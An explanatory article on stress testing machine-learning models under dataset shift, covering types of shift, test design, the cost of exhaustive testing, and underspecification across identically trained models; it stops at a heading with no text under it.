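# Stress tests for machine learning models under dataset shift: the missing standard and the cost of exhaustive testing

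## What dataset shift is and what a stress test checks

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its classifications mostly match theirs. Once the filter is in use, the emails it receives may differ from the training data, and its error rate may rise. This difference in the data is called dataset shift, or distribution shift, because the data in use have a different distribution (a different mix of cases) from the training data.

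A stress test checks whether a model meets a stated requirement that the usual test does not cover, such as "misspelling a word must not get spam past the filter". The tester chooses inputs for that purpose. Researchers have written stress tests for image classifiers, medical models, language models and robots. They have not agreed on which tests to run, how hard to make them or what score counts as a pass, and the work of running every test multiplies quickly.

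### What the held-out test guarantees

The usual test is the held-out test. Before training, the developer sets aside a random part of the collected emails, and after training counts how many of them the filter classifies correctly. Because the filter was not trained on these emails, it cannot score well by memorising its training data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the result of a held-out test as a contract about the model. The test estimates the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over examples (x, y) from P, the distribution that produced the training data. Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the input x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The contract covers the model's average performance on future data from P, so it does not apply if next year's mail comes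 from a different distribution.

A held-out score is also limited because it is an average. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that the score weights every example equally, so common cases affect it most and rare ones least. A model with 99% accuracy can have a severe weakness in the remaining 1%. The score also treats all errors alike, so a driving system's score drops as much when it misses a can on the road as when it misses a pedestrian.

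### Three forms of dataset shift

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), the book that gave the field its name, defines dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test, or P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). The joint distribution P(x, y) can be factored as P(y | x) P(x) or as P(x | y) P(y), and the three common forms of shift differ in which factor changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines these forms, and *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates them with a spam filter.

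In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the filter's new users receive much longer emails, from senders in other time zones, but an email with given features is as likely to be spam as it was before.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Raschka's filter is trained on mail that is half spam and is then used where only 10% of mail is spam, but the spam itself looks the same. Suppose the filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate mail. Out of 10,000 emails at the training mix, it blocks 4,750 spam emails and 250 legitimate ones, so 5% of the junk folder is legitimate mail. At the real mix, it blocks 950 spam emails and 450 legitimate ones, so the legitimate share rises to 32%. Accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss the change.

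In concept shift, P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same. Parcel notices read the same and arrive as often as before, but most are now spam because fraudsters have adopted the format. The old labels are therefore wrong, which is why Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this the hardest of the three shifts. They add that both probabilities can change at once, and in 2012 they considered such cases impossible to solve.

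Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their definitions because the field had no common vocabulary. They found authors using "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" for the same general idea, and definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another on whether P(y | x) may change. Usage is still inconsistent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) follows the older usage in giving a model that trains on daytime images and works at night as a case of covariate shift, but it illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes authors for calling methods robust to distributional shift after trying only a few particular changes. The definitions also have a mathematical gap. If the training data contain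 no emails in Portuguese, the training distribution doesn't define P(y | x) for such emails, so nobody can say whether it changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined wherever training and test inputs don't overlap.

In *Lecture 14* of an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Kellis says it is impossible to build a model that withstands every shift. Without some assumption about the new distribution, every label could flip, and a model that was always right would always be wrong. If P(y | x) stays fixed and every kind of input that occurs in use also had some chance of occurring in training, then unlimited training data would in principle be enough for the best possible performance under the new distribution. Kellis adds that dataset shift does not always hurt performance. A claim of robustness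 therefore has to specify the shift it covers, and a test of the claim has to produce that shift.

### Three families of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three families.

A stratified evaluation compares scores across subgroups. The tester picks a feature A, such as the language of an email, splits the held-out data into strata D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}, one for each value a, and scores the model on each. This requires no new data if the feature is already recorded. Suppose the filter judges 98% of English emails correctly and 70% of Spanish ones, and nine emails in ten are English. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If the mail service expands in Mexico and the proportions reverse, overall accuracy drops to 72.8%, although accuracy on each language is unchanged. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) show a gap of this kind in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world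 shifts. A model that labels land use in satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

A shifted evaluation still measures the average score, but on a test set drawn from a distribution P′ ≠ P that the tester defines. The tester can apply a transformation T to every input and keep the label, which turns each pair (x, y) into (T(x), y). For example, T might misspell one word in twenty in every email. The tester can also collect new examples with a different method or instrument.

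A contrastive evaluation checks, for each example, whether a model's outputs differ when they should not. It applies several transformations Tⱼ to each base input xᵢ to form a matched set zᵢ = (Tⱼ(xᵢ)), then compares the outputs within that set. It can use the same altered emails as a shifted evaluation, but it detects individual changes that an average can hide. For example, a filter might be right on 9,000 of 10,000 emails both before and after misspellings are added. If 500 verdicts went from right to wrong and 500 from wrong to right, the average would stay the same, even though one verdict in ten changed when it should not have.

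Analysts at the bank Wells Fargo have worked out a version for numerical data. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, alter each example K times within a small neighbourhood, whose size they call the budget, and compute

√( (1/K) Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ),

where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for the original example i and ŷᵢₖ its prediction for the k-th altered copy. They then average over all examples. Since the formula compares predictions with predictions, it needs no labels. It also has an obvious blind spot: a filter that calls every email legitimate scores a perfect zero. Prakash R and colleagues accordingly warn that a model which stays flat under large changes to important variables may have learned too little.

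*Robustness Gym* (2021), a software toolkit for testing language systems, divides the field differently, into four categories: subpopulations, transformations, evaluation sets and adversarial attacks. Adversarial attacks are inputs found by searching for ones that fool the model. Roughly, the toolkit splits the shifted evaluations into two categories and puts attacks in a separate one.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

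*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if existing images are modified to test robustness, and natural if the test set uses only unmodified images. The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated snow and other corruptions at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. ObjectNet is a natural test made up of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

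Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much, and the labels carry over from the original data. It is less certain that results on synthetic shifts predict results on natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reviews evidence that robustness to artificial blur is a good guide to robustness to real blur, but also cites experiments that found no correlation between the usual synthetic corruptions and natural ones. Testing on natural shifts avoids that doubt, but each one mixes many changes that nobody can separate afterwards. The natural shifts used in tests are also not a random sample of those that occur in the world. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, and left out several real shifts that had little effect on performance, including product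 reviews from other periods.

Even this distinction does not always hold in practice. *Environment* and *origin* should decide it, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) lists the standard CIFAR-100 test set as its "natural shift" for models trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, although this is a held-out test by the definitions above.

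### Average case and worst case

After choosing the inputs, a tester can report the model's average or worst-case performance. Koh and colleagues use both, depending on the problem. When a model has to work in places absent from its training data, such as a new hospital, they typically look at average error. When the training data contain all the groups but in unequal numbers, they look at the group with the highest error. They therefore report 32.8% for the satellite model.

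The worst case can also be defined for a single example. Taori and colleagues take video frames that look nearly identical to a person and count the model as right only if it is right on the worst frame in the neighbourhood. For pixel-level changes, *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) writes the worst case as δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ. Here δ* is the change, no larger than γ, that maximises the loss L of a model with parameters θ. The probabilistic alternative measures how often changes across the whole neighbourhood cause an error. The worst case is the right measure for security, because an attacker will look for δ*. The probability is more informative for changes that nobody chooses, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens.

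A model's worst score over 100 test conditions (each one shift at one severity) can never be better than its worst score over any 20 of them. A model tested under more conditions will therefore tend to look worse than an equally good one tested under fewer. A fair comparison of worst-case scores requires testing both models under the same conditions.

### What a protocol must fix

A stress-test protocol is a fixed procedure that leaves none of this to the tester's discretion. It has to specify eight choices, and the right-hand column gives one possible setting of each for the spam filter.

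| Choice | What the protocol settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Which differences from the training data to test | 20 ways of altering an email, such as misspelling words or adding a long signature |
| Severity | How strong to make each shift | Five levels, from one misspelled word in 100 to one in five |
| Data | Which examples to use, altered or unaltered, and where the labels come from | Held-out emails with their original labels |
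| Measure | What to compute, and at what decision threshold | Share of legitimate mail blocked and of spam let through, at the threshold the product will use |
| Number of examples | How many per test condition | 10,000 emails |
| Retrained models or repeats | How many times to retrain the model or rerun the test | Five retrainings, one run each |
| Way of combining scores | Average, weighted average or worst case | The worst test condition, with all scores listed |
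| Passing mark | What result is good enough | At most one legitimate email in 1,000 blocked, under every condition |

Published work differs on nearly every row. For example, the following studies all use ImageNet-C-style corruptions, but they differ in which shifts and severity levels they test. D'Amour and colleagues show results at level 5, the harshest. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) uses four corruptions at levels 1, 3 and 5 in its standard tests, and *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) uses five corruptions at three levels.

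It is not clear how strong an alteration should be. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that a weak alteration may produce no measurable change, a strong one may produce images that no real device would record, and the sensible level probably varies with the alteration, the dataset and the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to put its own corruptions on a common scale. Before testing any model, it compared clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset, using two standard measures of image similarity, and tuned the levels to fall within the range of the established benchmark. Even so, level 5 of the new corruptions was often harsher than level 5 of the natural ones, so corruptions at the same level can still differ in difficulty.

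Small decisions about data and metrics can make a model look better than it is. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, fixes each detector's confidence threshold in advance and keeps it the same for corrupted images, because a rescue team commits to one threshold before a mission. The paper argues that a buyer cannot compare results from three vendors who each use their own evaluation code. Another decision is how to score invalid answers. If a model gives valid answers to 80 out of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 90% if invalid answers are excluded and 72% if they count as wrong. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that take in several kinds of media, reports both figures whenever the choice affects the conclusion.

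For random corruptions, the same work tests up to three variants per example and reports the average with a 95% confidence interval, so that the score does not depend on one lucky draw. Repeating a test on one model does not replace retraining, because identical training procedures can produce models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour under shift. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it.

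*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) averages the results of five stress tests into one robustness score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 could mean 0.8 on every test, or 1 on four tests and 0 on the fifth. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots using images and instructions, gives every type of disturbance equal weight but acknowledges that a robot with frequent communication delays needs different weights from one that works in poor light. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, reports the largest drop in accuracy and the share of conditions in which the drop exceeds a tenth of the clean score.

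That last figure defines a severe failure but not how many severe failures a user should accept. Prakash R and colleagues have a related difficulty because their measure has no upper bound, so they recommend it more for comparing models than for judging one alone. Rostamzadeh and colleagues contrast this lack of a pass criterion with ordinary software engineering, where writing a test case includes writing down what counts as a pass. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) has a shorter list of requirements, which asks authors to specify the software that corrupts the images, the severity levels, the type of each corruption, the selection of images and the measure of distortion. These details are enough for someone else to rebuild the test images, but they don't settle how many models to train or what score would be good enough.

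Some researchers doubt that everyone should run the same tests. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test often does little to predict performance on another, and they suggest developing good practice for building tests around an application's requirements "rather than standardizing on specific benchmarks". Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend the same approach for large general-purpose medical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. Standardizing tests and tailoring them are partly compatible, since a protocol can require every tester to fill in all eight rows without dictating what goes in them. But two hospitals that fill them in differently still can't compare their scores, which was the buyer's complaint.

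### What exhaustive testing costs

Several rows of the table are numbers, and the numbers multiply:

cost = models × retrainings × test conditions × examples × repeats × price per prediction + cost of collecting and labelling data

For the spam filter, 5 retrainings × 20 shifts × 5 severities × 10,000 examples comes to 5 million predictions for one model, without repeats. A single held-out test of one trained filter takes 10,000. The whole programme costs $50 at a thousandth of a cent per prediction and $50,000 at one cent. Three repeats would triple either figure. These figures exclude the cost of retraining, which may well be higher than the cost of the predictions for a large model.

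Published experiments fit the pattern. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 settings and report about a billion predictions, or roughly 23,000 images for each pairing of model and setting. VLM-RobustBench has 42 corruptions at three severities plus 7 that are either on or off, which makes 133 test conditions for each model and dataset. It uses only 20% of the examples to limit computation. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* describes a more drastic reduction, in which each image receives just one corruption at one severity, in rotation. Rotation would cut the spam filter example from 5 million predictions to 50,000, but each retrained filter would then be tested on only 100 emails per condition.

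Labelling often takes more work than computation. Synthetic shifts reuse existing labels, so the last term of the formula is close to zero. For natural shifts, somebody has to find and label new examples. At ten seconds per email, labelling 10,000 emails takes about 28 hours, and doing this for 20 natural shifts would take over 550. Medical images need expert labellers, and Stammel and colleagues note that a large enough labelled set may not exist for rare conditions, new scanners or single clinics. In a running system, labels may arrive months late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, therefore recreate the observed shift on older data with known labels and test the model there. This avoids new labelling but depends on correctly identifying the cause of the shift, which can be difficult because a change in the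 population and a fault in the data pipeline can alter the inputs in the same way.

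## Identically trained models that fail different tests

The cost formula includes the number of retrainings because of a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues. They trained the same models many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The retrained models scored almost equally on held-out data, but their scores on stress tests varied much more, and the held-out scores gave little indication of which models would do well on those tests.

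The team's explanation was underspecification. Let F be all the models that a training procedure could return, and let F* ⊂ F be those whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. A held-out test can distinguish the models in F* from the rest of F but not from one another, so which of them the developer gets depends on chance.

### An epidemic model with many solutions

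The simplest example in the study involves no neural network. Epidemiologists often divide a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and describe an epidemic with three equations:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. The training procedure has to find β and D from the number of people infected on each day so far. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference.

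A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20, because 0.6 − 1/2 and 0.15 − 1/20 both equal 0.1. In a city of one million, the predicted peak is about 15,000 people infected at once with the first pair and about 300,000 with the second. The pair the procedure returns depends on the value of D where its search starts. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the model was correct and only information was missing. Epidemiologists get that information from other sources, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus (for D) and how often people meet (for β).

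Underspecification differs from the better-known failure in which a model learns a misleading pattern from its training data. For example, one skin cancer model came to rely heavily on the ink that doctors often use to mark suspicious lesions. Retraining that model would probably produce the same defect every time, because ink predicts cancer in the training photographs. With underspecification, only some retrained models have the defect. This is better for the developer, because a model without the defect exists and scores just as well on held-out data.

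The team also analysed a simple neural network mathematically. For any trained network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely changed the error of an independently trained network with the same held-out error.

### The retraining procedure

Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large neural network, so the study sampled them:

1. Train the model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The seed typically sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples.
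2. Score every model on held-out data and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Score every model on stress tests that suit the application.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores, check whether one predicts the other, and check that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

The check against chance is needed because small test sets give noisy scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) proves that, on average, the variance in accuracy on a finite test set overstates the variance in the models' true error. So some of the spread between seeds always comes from the test set.

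### Image classifiers

The largest set of models trained from scratch was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The team also fine-tuned (trained further on new data) 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. They tested both sets on ObjectNet and on the harshest level of several ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

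| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on held-out images. On average, the models classified 19.7% of the pixelated images correctly, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so sampling noise can explain less than 0.2 points of that standard deviation. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), a summary for a wider audience, describes the variation on some tests as "orders of magnitude" larger than on the standard one, but the figures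 in the table support one order of magnitude.

BiT is far more accurate than ResNet-50 under every corruption, but scores still vary between identically trained BiT models. They vary most under altered contrast, again by about 20 times the variation on held-out data. ResNet-50's scores vary most under pixelation, so testing ResNet-50 would not have shown where BiT's vary most.

The effect is smaller on the natural photographs of ObjectNet, where the standard deviation is twice the held-out figure for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. Models with similar average accuracy can still make different errors. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on an average of 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable because models that make more errors have more chances to disagree.

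### Medical models

The study trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs from several types of camera. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The study then tested them on a camera type absent from the training data and measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a diseased eye a higher risk than a healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still unlikely to be chance in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities on each familiar camera, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk could therefore get quite different referral rates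 from the two.

The evidence from ten skin-condition models is weaker. The team compared how much the models' accuracy varied on each of four skin types with the variation expected by chance, and only one type stood out (p = 0.03). Four such tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. The team calls the analysis exploratory.

Another 15 models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three network designs, each trained with five seeds. On held-out data, all of them scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. However, the models may have learned the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker for kidney injury,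 in the morning, and a measurement at another hour may mean that a doctor wants to watch the patient closely.

For the stress tests, the team shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, then also removed blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. The models' scores fell and varied more, especially with both changes. Two models with the same design but different random seeds both reversed some decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps did equally well on held-out data.

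### Weak correlation between stress tests

The language experiments used enough models to measure whether success on one test predicts success on another. The task, language inference, was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The team pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch on general text, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times for the task. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out sentences from genres seen in training.

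They then took two existing sets of stress tests. HANS contains sentence pairs that defeat the common shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" would be such a pair. The tests by Naik and colleagues alter sentences, for example by misspelling words or adding empty phrases such as "and true is true". The table shows how similarly the tests ranked the 100 models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

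| Stress test | With held-out accuracy | With the spelling test | With HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sentences of unequal length | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Negation | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | – | −0.1 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| HANS | 0.07 | −0.1 | – |

If two tests are unrelated, the ten best models on one will include, on average, only one of the ten best on the other. Choosing the model that handles misspellings best therefore doesn't help find one that does well on HANS. Each added requirement shrinks the pool further, so if 90% of models pass each of twelve unrelated tests, only 28% pass all twelve. High correlations appeared mainly between near-duplicate tests, such as spelling errors in familiar and unfamiliar genres (0.8), so a tester could drop one test from such a pair and lose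 little information.

We would expect low correlations in the held-out accuracy column because these models' held-out scores hardly differ. That reason doesn't apply to the other two columns, since scores on most of the stress tests varied substantially. However, the correlations describe only retrained copies of one model. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger image models trained on more data tend to improve on many robustness tests together.

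### Why a result belongs to one trained model

The five pretrained BERT models were also tested on StereoSet, which measures whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. Changing the seed could have moved a model several places up or down that leaderboard. In a test of whether models link pronouns to jobs by gender stereotype, 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT showed correlations with real employment statistics ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model.

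Because of such differences, the authors treat a stress-test result as applying only to the trained model that was tested. Pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to the variation. On many of the inference tests, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT had scores closer to one another than to those of models fine-tuned from other pretrained BERTs, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's language model may inherit weaknesses that came from the random seed used in pretraining.

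How many models need testing depends on the claim. A hospital that buys one finished model can test that model alone, because every copy behaves the same way. The result no longer applies once the supplier retrains the model, even if the new version has the same held-out score. A researcher who claims that one design is more robust than another has to test several retrained versions of each.

### Seed variation in recent models

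Newer and larger models than BERT can show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, six times on 460 hours of audiobooks. Every run started from identical parameters, so the seed changed little beyond the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The share of words transcribed wrongly varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run that did best on the held-out audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. In a version of the model four times as large, three runs differed by 0.06 points on held-out speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on most, but not all, of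 the study's fairness measures.

The usual error bars miss this variation between identically trained models because they only reflect the random choice of test examples. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate in another dataset, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs, while the error bar for a single run spanned 1.76 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a fine-tuned language model. The sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points, and the variation between identical training runs was about twice as large.

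Other studies are more reassuring. In the largest, *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found training generally very consistent, apart from some outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the predictions of the largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, and finds that two of the nine differ clearly from the rest. Both had sudden jumps in their training loss, which would have warned a developer before any stress test. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

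This does not show that size solves the problem. Fehlauer and colleagues measured average agreement over words, and they found less agreement on rare words than on common ones, while stress tests often concern rare inputs. However, the seed may change a study's scores without changing its conclusion. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate how trustworthy its answers are. The variance between seeds grew with the size of the shift, but the general pattern of decline stayed the same. Averaging over three datasets reduced one method's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05.

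### What retraining adds to the cost

D'Amour and colleagues used 420 training runs in their main neural-network experiments: 50 of ResNet-50, 30 of BiT, 20 of the two medical image models, 15 of the kidney model, five pretrainings of BERT and 300 BERT fine-tunings for three tasks. Training everything once would have taken 11 runs. Repeated training adds the number of retrainings multiplied by the price of one run to the cost formula. If training the spam filter costs $200, five retrainings add $1,000, which is 20 times the $50 that 5 million predictions cost at the lower of the two rates above.

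A larger test set is no substitute for retraining. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examine claims that one medical imaging method beats another. For methods that outline organs or tumours, they write the uncertainty in the difference between two scores as

SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE_test comes from the limited number of test images, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's score across seeds. More images reduce only SE_test. If both methods vary by one point, the other two terms leave an uncertainty of √2, or about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test images, method A would need a lead of about 2.3 points to bring the risk of a wrong ranking below 5%. Averaging five retrainings of each method would cut that to about one point.

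Sanchez and colleagues needed leads of more than three points in their simulations, which use finite test sets. They took the one-point variation from studies with at most a few hundred images, and they expect this variation to be smaller on larger datasets.

No single number of retrainings suits every test. Ginjala and colleagues calculated how many runs per system a researcher needs to detect a given difference in fairness, measured as the highest error rate of any group divided by the lowest. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio took five runs for ethnic groups and 94 for accents, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". With the larger training set, ethnic groups needed only one run. These estimates are rough because they come from only six seeds. In practice researchers use fewer runs or none. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three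 seeds, notes that such comparisons are rare for large models because fine-tuning is expensive.

Changing the seed also reveals only part of the problem, because developers make many other choices that may leave held-out scores unchanged, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying these would expose a much larger F*. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately searched for different models by training several at once and penalising any two that responded to the same features of an image. The resulting models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of them. The method also uncovered useful features that ordinary training had missed.

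### Tailored tests or common benchmarks

D'Amour and colleagues use these results to argue for tests tailored to the application. They reason that some aspect of any complex model will almost certainly be underspecified, and that this matters only if the application depends on that aspect. A kidney model, for example, has to keep working when the laboratory changes its schedule. Benchmarks of blurred photographs don't test for that, and the weak correlations suggest that a general benchmark couldn't replace the missing test. Whoever writes the test therefore needs to know the application, state the requirement precisely and check that the result is stable.

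*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a requirement, using models that predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chances if everything else is equal, but two models with different designs violated this rule in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should have a one-way effect and built the answers into training. The constrained model satisfied the rules and performed as well as before. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' earlier prediction that a constraint need not reduce held-out performance when it settles a choice the data leave open.

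Tailored requirements like these still leave developers with scores that can't be compared. Hinns, Fan and colleagues, in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification*, object that researchers have described underspecification only qualitatively. They want a number for comparing training procedures, because without one nobody can tell whether a new procedure is an improvement. Eche (2021) wants stress tests to become for radiology what crash tests are for cars, but *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* reports that there is no consensus on what stress testing includes.

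The crash-test comparison fits a finished model well, since its copies are more alike than any two cars. It fits a model that the supplier retrains every month only if somebody repeats the tests each time. Because results on different tests are only weakly correlated, passing some tests is little evidence about the others. A short common benchmark will therefore miss many failures, and a tailored set of tests will miss whatever its designer didn't think of.

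### Measuring disagreement between explanations

Hinns and colleagues propose a measure that compares the reasons for models' predictions and needs no specially designed test. They illustrate the idea with strings of five digits. The strings 01101, 11101, 11111 and 01111 are positive, and 00000, 00010, 10010 and 10000 are negative. The rule "positive if the second digit is 1" classifies all eight correctly, but so do the same rules for the third and fifth digits, so three models could have perfect scores for three different reasons. Adding the string 10111 as a negative example eliminates the rules for the third and fifth digits.

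For real data, the method trains K models that all exceed a chosen accuracy. It then computes SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the input features, adds them up over the dataset and ranks the features for each model. The score is the average agreement between these rankings over all pairs of models:

T = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ τᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j,

where τᵢⱼ is the Kendall rank correlation between the rankings of models i and j. T is 1 if all models rank the features identically. Hinns and colleagues used K = 100, which gives 4,950 pairs. Their models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On four public datasets and on British COVID-19 data, T rose as they added training examples, as it should if more data leave fewer choices open.

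Hinns (2022), in *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI*, later found the Kendall version unreliable. Tiny changes in the contributions of unimportant features can reorder the whole ranking, and the problem gets worse with more features. Measures that compare the contributions themselves, such as cosine similarity, were more consistent. The method takes little computation for small models. Training 100 forests of ten trees on a dataset about abalone and computing their explanations took 21 seconds on a 64-core machine. For ResNet-50, though, 100 models would be twice as many as D'Amour and colleagues trained.

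Explanations can also agree when every model relies on the wrong feature. A hundred skin cancer models that all relied on ink would receive an excellent score. Hinns tested the measure mainly by adding training data, which doesn't show that a low score predicts failures under shift, and the thesis sets no threshold below which a training procedure counts as underspecified. The score also rates the procedure rather than individual models, so a developer can't use it to choose the best of the 100, and a hospital that has bought a single finished model can't compute it.

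## 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions

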